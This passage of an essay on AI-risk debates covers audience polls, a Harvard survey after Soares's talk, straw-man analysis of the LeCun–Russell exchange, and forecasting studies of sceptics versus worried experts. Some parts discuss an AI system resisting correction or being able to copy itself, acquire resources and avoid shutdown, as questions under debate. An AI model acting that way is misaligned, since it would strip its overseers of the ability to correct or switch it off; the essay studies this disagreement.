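In each of these debates, and in Hanson's debate with Caplan, the side that started behind won. That fits Hanson's remark about contrarians, though four debates are too few to prove it.

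Organisers can deal with some of these problems. Epstein explains in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that the Soho Forum's app counts only people who vote both before and after its debates, so a side cannot win because its opponents went home early. He admits that voters can still "game" the system. A sceptic could vote yes at the start and no at the end, and 30 such people in an audience of 1,000 would create a three-point swing. Intelligence Squared has gone further since 2012 by recording how individuals moved between for, against and undecided, according to *Winning a Debate*. These records let readers distinguish an audience in which few people changed their minds from one in which many did so in opposite directions.

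### The survey at Harvard

Kestin and Soares also followed individuals, but asked them for probabilities instead of a yes or no. On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people were present, and Kestin and Soares could match questionnaires from before and after the event for 89 of them.

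Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most respondents (54) chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 chose a lower one.

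People who knew little about the subject beforehand were the most likely to change their estimates. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to follow up the objections, but they rightly treat two people as weak evidence.

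This audience was unusual even before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent when asked a similar question, though it did not tell them to assume unimpeded development. People who spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are likely to be worried already, or at least interested. The audience survey results also leave out about half of those present, and Soares, the speaker, helped write the survey.

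The survey also had no control group. Kestin and Soares could have chosen half the audience at random to answer the second questionnaire before the talk, which would have shown how much answers change when people see the same question twice. Another group could have heard a sceptic. If its estimates had fallen by six points, the most likely explanation would be that newcomers move towards whoever is speaking. With 29 people going up and only 6 going down, something at the event probably raised the estimates, but the survey cannot show how much of the rise came from Soares's arguments, his manner or a wish to agree with him.

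Confidence rose too, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people whose estimates went up tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and felt clearer about them, but a listener who believed a misleading argument would also feel clearer.

### Do audiences reward accurate replies?

*Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) provides the best evidence on what wins staged debates. It studied 108 Intelligence Squared debates from 2006 to 2015, on subjects ranging from foreign policy to organic food. Each debate had seven-minute openings, about half an hour of discussion and two-minute conclusions, and the winner was the side with the bigger gain in votes.

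Zhang and colleagues looked for words that one side introduced during the discussion and the other side then used at least twice. They found about ten per debate. Winners took up more of their opponents' words than losers did. Predictions of the winner based on this and similar measures were right 63 to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for predictions based on laughter and applause and 50 per cent for guessing.

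This suggests that engaging with an opponent helps a debater, but not that representing the opponent fairly does. Annotators checked a sample of 50 of the shared words. They found that the other side had challenged the point in 26 cases and supported it in 7, while 4 cases were unclear. They rejected the remaining 13 as invalid, and Zhang and colleagues explain that many of the shared words referred to different ideas in different places. They treated this as a flaw in their method, but such cases would be a good place to look for misreading. In 2026, for example, LeCun and Bengio used "goal" to mean different things.

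One of the study's examples shows how a debater can respond to an opponent's point and still misread it. In a debate about whether millennials stood a chance, one speaker said millennials had an advantage on social media because they were "digital natives". The other side answered that Generation X was also known as the digital generation, and that it was inaccurate to call millennials the only one. The first speaker had not said "only" in the passage that Zhang and colleagues quote. The reply still counts as engagement, and the side that made it won the debate.

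Later research has not filled this gap. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 written debates between a language model and 20 experienced human debaters, each rated by five people. The model won 51.2 per cent of the debates. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but not on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality. Raters' opinions tended to move towards the side they thought had won, whether that side was the model or a human. A rater who missed a straw man could easily give the win to the debater who used it and then adopt that debater's view.

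## How to reconstruct an exchange and find where it went astray

To notice a straw man, a rater has to compare the reply with what the other side claimed, which is hard to do while listening to a debate but can be done afterwards with a transcript. Sotala, Turner and Byrnes each did this for one exchange, relying largely on their own judgement. A reader who wants others to be able to check the result can follow six steps.

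1. Split the transcript into turns, and each turn into separate claims.
2. Write each claim as a full sentence, including how likely the speaker thinks it is, by when, and under what conditions.
3. Add the premises that the argument needs but the speaker left out, and mark them as additions.
4. Link each reply to the particular claim or premise it attacks.
5. Check that claim against the speaker's own words elsewhere.
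6. Label the reply a hit, a straw man, a scope shift, a changed question or no answer.

A reply is a hit if it addresses the claim as the speaker meant it, even if the argument is bad. Each label should cover one reply to one claim, because someone can answer one point fairly and distort the next. The organisers of a 2026 competition on political evasion similarly split multi-part interview questions into single questions, according to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), so that each label would show how well the politician had answered one question.

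### Mapping what people said

Inference anchoring theory is a method for mapping the arguments in a dialogue. *QT30* (Hautli-Janisz, Kikteva and colleagues, 2022) used it to analyse 30 episodes of the BBC's Question Time, in which members of the public question a panel. The analyst copies out short pieces of the transcript with the speakers' names, rewrites each piece as a sentence that makes sense by itself, and then links the sentences. An inference link means one sentence gives a reason for another, a conflict link means two sentences are incompatible, and a rephrase link means one sentence restates another.

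The links between a speaker's remarks often depend on what the other person said. In an example from *Recognising Argumentation In Dialogical Context* (2014), Bob says that we should increase funding for science, Alice asks why, and Bob says that science is necessary for successful industry. Bob never says "because", but Alice's question shows that his second remark is a reason for his first.

The "anchoring" in the name means that every sentence and link on the map must lead back to something a person said. This makes some misreadings easier to find. When a speaker begins "My opponent says that...", the analyst can look for the opponent's words and check whether the new sentence restates them.

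The method needs one change to work well on arguments about risk. Its guidelines tell analysts to leave out phrases such as "I think", which express the speaker's attitude to a claim, except in the rare cases where that attitude is in dispute. In debates about existential risk, it often is. An analyst who shortens "I think AI might escape our control" to "AI will escape our control" introduces a scope shift before the opponent replies.

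Unstated premises also need separate treatment, since nobody's words anchor them. They are common in these debates, as Koçak and colleagues found.

### Weak men and hollow men

In the usual straw man, a speaker misrepresents one argument. In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), Talisse and Aikin identified another form, in which a speaker picks a weak opponent and so makes the whole opposition look weaker than it is. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) considers whether philosophers do this in their ordinary teaching.

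Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, call this second form the weak man. It can also involve picking the weakest of one person's arguments. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, someone gives three reasons for eating local food: it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, it does not travel far, and it supports local farms. A critic shows that shorter journeys save very little fuel, then calls the whole idea ludicrous. Someone could do the same to the 2023 pause letter by refuting the signatory who had not read all of it and treating that as an answer to Bengio. A writer worried about AI risk could refute Andreessen's comparison of AI with novels and lifts, then dismiss every sceptic.

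An analyst who labels replies one at a time can easily miss a weak man, which is a reply that answers only the other side's weaker reasons. The critic of local food, for example, would be labelled a hit, because the reply addresses a reason that some supporters do give. The analyst should therefore also list the reasons that went unanswered.

Aikin and Casey's third form is the hollow man, a silly position that the speaker invents and attributes to a vague opponent, often with the words "some say". It is hard to show that nobody holds such a position. For example, Mozilla's 2023 statement named no opponent, but some people did hold a view close to the one it rejected.

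A distortion is not always a fallacy. A music teacher who tells a pupil that her playing sounds like a tortured cat exaggerates only to make her notice her intonation. *Don't Feed The Trolls* argues that distortion becomes fallacious when a speaker uses it to end a discussion too early or make an opponent seem unworthy of a hearing. An analyst can therefore call a reply a straw man without accusing anyone of bad faith.

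Aikin and Casey write that the only way to detect a straw man is to know what the correct representation is, which is why the fifth step, checking the speaker's own words, is so important. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton pointed out that it can be hard to determine someone's real position. People also change their wording, as Yudkowsky did about the speed of an intelligence explosion. A critic who quoted the first version may have been accurate at the time, so the analyst should record the date of every quotation.

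### The argument over click-throughs

A passage from the 2019 Facebook thread illustrates the steps. Russell had said that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, and mentioned social media that maximise click-throughs, or how often users click on what they see. LeCun replied that people need a way to change objectives quickly when problems appear. He wrote that Facebook had stopped maximising click-throughs several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

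Russell answered that this "makes my point for me". He argued that Facebook had given an objective to a system that reached billions of people for hours every day, then dropped the objective because it was wrong. LeCun called the story "unremarkable", saying that people correct bad side effects when they emerge.

Both men thought that the same event proved them right. Written out in full, Russell's argument is roughly this:

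- R1. Facebook's platform is very powerful, because it reaches billions of people for hours a day.
- R2. Facebook gave it the objective of maximising click-throughs.
- R3. That objective was wrong, which is why Facebook dropped it.
- R4. So capable companies sometimes give powerful systems the wrong objective.
- R5. (Added) They may do the same with a machine far more intelligent than people.
- R6. (Added) They may then be unable to correct the objective before the machine does irreversible harm.
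- R7. So it is dangerous to build such a machine to pursue a fixed objective.

LeCun's argument starts from the same facts:

- L1. Nobody can predict every effect of a fixed objective.
- L2. Maximising click-throughs had bad effects.
- L3. Facebook noticed them and changed the objective.
- L4. So people can correct the objective of a powerful system that is already in use.
- L5. (Added) They will notice in time if a far more intelligent machine has the wrong objective.
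- L6. They will be able to change it, because they can modify a machine directly.
- L7. So a wrong objective is unlikely to become an existential threat.

The added premises need support from outside the exchange. L5 fits LeCun's later remarks to The Hub about gradual progress and testing, and R6 fits Russell's example of the coffee robot.

In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, LeCun then did much of the analyst's work himself by listing where he and Russell perhaps agreed and disagreed. Three of the four possible agreements amount to his view that people must keep updating objectives because nobody can foresee every effect. The fourth is that there should be an easy way to train small parts of an objective through interaction, much as people educate children. He thought they perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful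 system with a bad objective that nobody could change.

The thread contains no reply from Russell to this list, but he had already written that "fortunately" Facebook was able to reset the objective. LeCun had written, "There will be mistakes, no doubt." So they agreed, or nearly agreed, on R1 to R4 and L1 to L4, and LeCun had no obvious reason to reject R5. The remaining conflict is between R6 and L5 and L6, and the crux is whether people could still change a powerful system's objective in time.

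People can correct a system's objective only if they notice the harm and make the change before the system can stop them or the damage becomes irreversible. If they need two years to notice and six months to make the change, they will succeed if the system leaves them five years, but not if it leaves them one.

Facebook's experience is evidence about *n* and *c*, since people noticed the problem and fixed it. It provides very little evidence about *b*, because the platform could not plan to stop its engineers from changing it. Both men could cite the case confidently because Russell was right that the objective was wrong and LeCun was right that Facebook could correct it, but neither fact shows what would happen with a machine that could resist. Bengio came closest to this point at the end of the thread, when he wrote that more powerful systems would make mistakes more damaging and leave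 less time to react.

Russell gave better evidence about *b* in another comment. LeCun had claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", and Russell asked whether anyone had designed climate change. In his account, fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier and campaigned successfully to keep burning carbon. If a company is a kind of profit-maximising machine, as Russell thought, then a powerful system delayed its own correction for decades. LeCun had already admitted that attempts to correct companies and governments sometimes fail. But the comparison only partly supports R6, because companies resist through people and politics, and engineers cannot rewrite a company's objectives as they can a program's.

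The main replies can now receive labels.

| Reply | Claim it attacks | Label |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: Facebook changed its objective | Russell: nobody can choose the right objective in advance, so AI needs a new design | Hit |
| Russell: Facebook chose the wrong objective | LeCun: only "unbelievably stupid" people would leave out safeguards | Scope shift |
| LeCun: people correct bad effects as they emerge | Russell: wrong objectives in powerful systems are dangerous | Hit |
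| Russell: nobody designed climate change | LeCun: people have to design existential threats on purpose | Hit |
| None from LeCun | Russell: Facebook's pursuit of profit means that "we cannot switch it off" | No answer |

Russell's restatement broadened LeCun's claim in a way that is easy to overlook. LeCun wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give an open-ended objective to a "super-intelligent (and super-powerful)" machine without safeguards. In Russell's version, only "extremely stupid" people would give a super-powerful machine the wrong objective. This left out the safeguards and the intelligence, although Russell openly said that Facebook's platform was "not super-smart". His example does refute the broader claim that capable companies avoid wrong objectives, so another analyst could reasonably call it a hit. Either way, "QED" was premature because the argument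 still needed R6.

LeCun and Russell also seem to have used "fixed" differently. For LeCun, an objective was no longer fixed if people could change it. Russell thought the platform was probably still optimising a fixed objective even after Facebook reset it, because it treated whatever objective it had as certain. Changing the objective more often would satisfy LeCun but not Russell.

Later evidence that bears on L3 comes from a 2026 trial over social media's effects on a young user, in which Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. Island Times' *Mark Zuckerberg tells court Meta no longer designs apps to maximise screen* reports that jurors saw emails from 2014 and 2015 with goals for increasing time spent on the app. Zuckerberg said the company had since changed its approach. But according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media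 addiction trial*, jurors saw "milestones" that projected a rise in daily Instagram use from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026. He called time spent a proxy for whether people find the platform valuable.

This gives some support to Russell's remark about profit, because a company can change an algorithm's objective without changing its own. It does not refute LeCun, because he was talking about Facebook and because a company can track time spent without training its algorithms to maximise it.

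### Charity and partisanship

Supplying missing premises requires some charity, but too much charity gives a speaker a position he never held. Aikin and Casey call this kind of inappropriate improvement an "iron man" in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016).

*Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of an American television interviewer who asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor about Ronald Reagan's tax rises. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan had cut taxes overall, then accused the interviewer of dishonesty. But Cantor had not made this more defensible claim, and by attributing it to him, the blogger made a fair question look like a distortion.

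A charitable reader might replace LeCun's claim about explicit design with the more plausible claim that people are unlikely to create an existential threat by accident. Russell's reply about climate change would then seem to attack a straw man, though it was a fair answer to what LeCun wrote. An analyst can avoid this by judging the reply against LeCun's original words and using the charitable version to look for the crux of the disagreement.

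Analysts may also be more charitable to their own side. Someone who agrees with Russell will be tempted to call his "QED" a hit, and someone who agrees with LeCun will be tempted to call it a straw man. Analysts can guard against this by imagining the same remark coming from the other side and asking whether they would change the label. It is better to have a person from each camp label the exchange separately before they compare results, and best to ask the speaker, as Ngo did with his summaries of Yudkowsky.

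The surviving record can introduce bias too. Someone checking a claim about Yudkowsky can search years of his blog posts, but there is less to search for a speaker who mostly gives interviews. The 2019 thread survives in a copy on LessWrong, where many readers worry about AI, though Pace offered to edit the copy if anyone quoted in it asked.

### How far do analysts agree?

Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa (κ), which allows for the matches that people would get by chance:

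κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts each label 50 of 100 replies as misreadings, they should agree on about 50 replies by chance. If they agree on 80, κ is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. κ is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

Annotators tend to agree more on tidy text by one author. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) reports a κ of 0.83 for identifying premises and 0.64 for claims. *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads Based on Parallel Constrained Pointer Architecture* (2018) reports that annotators of online discussions at first reached only 0.42 for one kind of link between parts of an argument, and attributes this to badly structured writing. People mapping a Facebook thread are likely to have similar trouble agreeing.

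The Question Time analysts scored 0.56 on a combined measure of agreement on how to divide the text, how to link its parts and what each speaker was doing. An earlier project scored 0.75 on the same measure. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues point out that their figure covers 38 analysts with varying experience, whereas another project with high agreement tested only two.

Hautli-Janisz, Schad and Reed (2022), in *Disagreement space in argument analysis*, compared two independent maps of each of 67 excerpts to see why the analysts disagreed. They found 1,402 disagreements. In 65 per cent, an analyst had broken the guidelines, for instance by marking a reply as an answer when it did not answer the question. Another 20 per cent came from vague language, and the other 15 per cent came from passages with two equally valid readings. In a discussion of Covid, for example, the politician Andy Burnham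 said "So creeping up", which one analyst took to be about deaths and another about cases.

Better training could therefore remove many disagreements, but not all. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because a single senior analyst sorted the disagreements.

The labels in the sixth step most closely resemble those used to classify politicians' answers to interviewers. SemEval, a yearly competition in language processing, used 3,756 questions and answers from White House interviews. *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports agreement between annotators of κ = 0.64 when they sorted answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and refusals. Agreement fell to 0.48 when they chose among nine more specific labels, such as dodging and deflection. An analyst of the AI debates can probably expect more agreement about whether a reply missed its target than about whether it was a straw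 man or a scope shift.

People agree even less about how good an argument is. *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment* (2020) reports that experts and crowd workers reached at most 0.21 on a similar measure of agreement when rating debate forum posts. One post defended censorship by saying that if everyone believed what the leader told them, the country would not need its firing squads. One annotator missed the irony and thought the argument very weak, while another thought the irony made it highly effective. It therefore makes sense to label a reply before judging its quality.

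A "no answer" label needs similar caution. Analysts linked answers to only 899 of 2,353 questions asked on Question Time. Some of the others were rhetorical, and people leave many questions unanswered without meaning to evade them.

### Can language models do the work?

Language models could label far more exchanges than people have time for, but some still link replies to their targets poorly. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, gave models excerpts from Question Time, Reddit and a mystery game and asked them to find the arguments and connect them. On Question Time, no model got more than 44 per cent of its proposed links right or found more than 24 per cent of the links that human analysts had marked.

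Once a model had connected the right two statements, it was usually right about whether one supported or attacked the other. But the models mostly linked neighbouring statements and missed links between more distant ones. They also did poorly on remarks such as "You are wrong" that make sense only in context. Both weaknesses would be a serious problem in the 2019 thread, where Russell's "QED" answers something LeCun said many comments earlier.

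Bhargava and colleagues tested fairly small models, and larger ones may do much better. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the easier task of deciding whether a text supports or opposes a given position. It was right 91.9 per cent of the time on one collection of arguments and 78.0 per cent on another, where it could also answer that the text contained no argument. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored a little over 60 per cent on the first and about 56 per cent on the second. The models still had difficulty with implicit criticism and with matching an argument to a specific claim, both of which are relevant to reconstructing an exchange.

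Models have also done fairly well at judging whether politicians answer questions. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that a combination of language models scored 80 out of 100 in the SemEval competition when choosing among three labels, and 59 when choosing among nine. The scoring was generous, since a prediction counted as correct if it matched the label given by any one of several annotators. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) found that its model mainly confused ambivalent answers with clear ones, as human annotators had. The model's errors may partly reflect real uncertainty about the right label.

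Tests of whether models can recognise fallacies are less useful for this purpose. In one task in *ArgBench* (2026), models read a single sentence and chose from a list of fallacies that included attacking an exaggerated version of an opponent's position. Two of the models mistook appeals to emotion for other fallacies. But even a perfect score would show little about detecting straw men in a debate, because a model would also need the opponent's words to tell whether a sentence misrepresents them.

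For now, a model could suggest which earlier claim each reply attacks, and a person could check these links against the transcript. That person would still have to read the whole exchange, because a model that finds only a quarter of the links will miss most of the misreadings.

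## How much disagreement remains once the misreading is removed

Identifying the misreadings in an exchange does not show whether they affected the disagreement. LeCun and Russell misread each other in 2019, but they might have disagreed just as much without the misreadings. People in such disputes may be rejecting views the other side does not hold, or they may understand each other well enough but believe different facts, start from different assumptions or trust different kinds of evidence.

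Discussing AI risk at length should bring people's views much closer if misunderstanding is what divides them. If they instead start from different assumptions, they should learn to state each other's views accurately and still disagree. Both causes can be at work, so it matters how much of the disagreement discussion resolves, and why.

People can fail to converge without being stubborn. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start with the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge. Perfectly rational people can still disagree if they start with different probabilities. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1 per cent and a worried person at 25 per cent, and both learn something they consider ten times more likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe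 than if it is not. Each should multiply their odds by ten, which takes the sceptic to about 1 per cent and the worried person to about 77 per cent. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 76, even though they interpret the evidence in the same way.

### Two months of structured argument

The best test so far is a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, and specialists in various dangers. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. Participants had four months for discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much. Scott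 Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months among a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them.

The institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and only one main question. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent and explained their reasons well. They also recruited 11 worried participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended many of these worried participants.

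Participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each had a call with someone from the other group in which both had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics also read essays making the case for concern and questioned three experts on AI risk, so they had more help understanding the other side than the worried participants did.

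At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant at 25 per cent. At the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Even if discussion caused all of this change, it closed only about a fifth of the gap.

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but discussion probably caused much less of this change than it might appear. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the sixth gave no reason.

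The definition of catastrophe mattered a great deal, as the participant who thought more about takeover shows. Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion. This excluded AI taking permanent control of a world with billions of people in it, which many on the worried side would call an existential catastrophe. But the gap remained when the question allowed for survivors. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the worried side gave a median probability of 32 per cent and the other side 1 per cent.

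### Could they state each other's case?

In a final survey, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry rests on theory. Worried participants attributed much the same arguments to them. Sceptics listed instrumental convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless as the worried group's best arguments. One sceptic, writing as a member of the worried group, even complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness".

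As Rosenberg and colleagues say, this is moderate evidence against the idea that misunderstanding explains the gap. But they were the ones who compared the lists, and they knew which group had written each answer. They never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants said unprompted that it had not.

In the lists, sceptics were also much more likely than worried participants to give caution about unlikely but terrible disasters as a good reason for concern. Most of the worried group did not think the disaster unlikely. Sceptics may have found caution the easiest reason to accept because it does not require a high estimate of the risk. Worried speakers sometimes encourage sceptics to read their concern this way, as Tegmark did in Toronto when he asked for agreement only that the risk was "not zero".

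### What would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would be expected to change people's estimates of the long-term risk. The crux that most narrowed the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median worried participant 25 per cent.

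Even this crux would close little of the gap. In the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues treat as typical, the estimates began 22.7 points apart. If evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the gap would widen to about 30.3 points, because the worried participant would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If they did not, it would narrow to 19.2. The pair's combined forecast gave the discovery a 22 per cent chance, so the expected gap is:

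0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The remaining gap is about one point smaller than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5 per cent on a logarithmic measure. Most of it would come from the worried side becoming less concerned if nothing alarming turned up.

For both worried participants and sceptics, the most informative question due for an answer by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25 per cent to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic's would not change. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me". The two groups disagree about whom to trust, and a better summary of instrumental convergence would not resolve that.

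Sceptics also tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has four independent items, each with an even chance, the first method gives about a 6 per cent chance of extinction and the second about a 6 per cent chance of survival. Hanson used the sceptics' method on Shapira in 2024, with seven steps. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much cleverer than themselves.

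People do not always predict correctly what will change their minds. Worried participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their risk estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because of policy. They also considered two hypothetical events in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. After about ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said these events would raise the risk to 37 per cent. After about an hour, the median answer was 17 per cent, lower than the estimate without the events. Some may have decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting.

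### A disagreement about dates

The groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100, counting only mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Both groups also estimated when AI might first cause something very bad, meaning extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

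| When it happens | Median worried participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100 per cent because each is the median answer to a separate question.)

On these figures, describing the sceptics as people who think AI is safe would be a scope shift. Some of them considered a 1 per cent risk of extinction high. But the agreement is about a period of a thousand years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting that far ahead. A danger expected in 2300 also gives people much less reason to stop a training run today.

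### Later forecasts

The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute also checked the earlier tournament's short-term forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions on several kinds of risk that had answers by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it reached that standard in 2025. On this record, neither side has a good reason to defer to the other.

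Experts also disagree a great deal with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between people and half from each person's uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. By late 2026 an OpenAI model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Alexander pointed out in his open letter to Pinker.

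Such events may persuade people more than arguments do. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. This does not show that the sceptics have become worried about existential risk. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has since asked the panel a more relevant question, how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

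All these participants volunteered to make careful forecasts, and people who argue in public may misunderstand each other more. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk from different guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. Using language models, they classified 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs as conclusions that one person could not consistently hold together, compared with 37 per cent in the debate about jobs. In the models' comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy, both men considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time, but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from failures.

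Almost a fifth of the apparent conflicts about existential risk were between compatible conclusions, but the rest, about 82 per cent, were real. That figure is rough because each conclusion appears in many pairs and the guests were not answering each other.

### Does knowing the terms make people worry?

Field's survey of 111 AI experts seems to support misunderstanding as the explanation for the disagreement. Most of the experts knew no more than the name of instrumental convergence, and a third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem. Those who knew such terms tended to worry more. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

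Learning the main safety concepts would not necessarily make sceptics worry. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from their varying exposure" to the main safety considerations. Field suggests something similar, and calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong. But the correlation for instrumental convergence was weak, and even a strong one would not show whether familiarity or concern came first, since people who already worry about AI have a good reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary.

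The mix of people in the survey could also produce the pattern. About 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a fellowship in the subject. In a hypothetical group of 100 experts, ten are safety researchers, all of whom know the term and none of whom think the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, ten know the term and 80 do not, and half of each group think the risks are overstated. In total, five of the 20 people who know the term think the risks are overstated (25 per cent), compared with 40 of the 80 who do not know it (50 per cent). This difference appears even though learning the term has changed nobody's mind.

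Sceptics could use the same weak reasoning against the most worried experts. Field found that these experts were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic might say that they worry because they do not understand the engineering.

Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Each expert read one of four randomly assigned passages. Three warned about dangerous technology, including one by Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. We can infer little from the result about what a month of study would do. The survey of Soares's Harvard audience suggests that arguments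 can shift newcomers' opinions.

### Bengio changed his mind and LeCun did not

Bengio is a useful test of the two explanations because he understood the arguments years before they alarmed him. In 2019 he summarised both sides of the Facebook thread fairly and thought it reasonable to expect that people would cope. Less than four years later he argued in Toronto that AI was an existential threat. His fair summary suggests that misunderstanding was not what kept him from being more concerned in 2019.

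Bengio's own account is mostly about how soon AI would become powerful. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed the winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. In August 2023 he published an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, about how rational colleagues with similar values can disagree so strongly. He wrote that for most of his career AI had seemed so far from human abilities that he did not think about its harmful uses, and that he had not been "paying enough attention to the possibility of losing control to superhuman AIs".

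The remark about attention doesn't fit either explanation neatly. A person can follow an argument, restate it correctly and still not ask what it would mean if it were true. Bengio told TIME that it was psychologically hard to realise that work he had thought good for humanity might be catastrophic, which may be why he did not ask sooner. But it would be unfair to assume that LeCun has the same difficulty, and people whose careers depend on warning about AI have their own motives.

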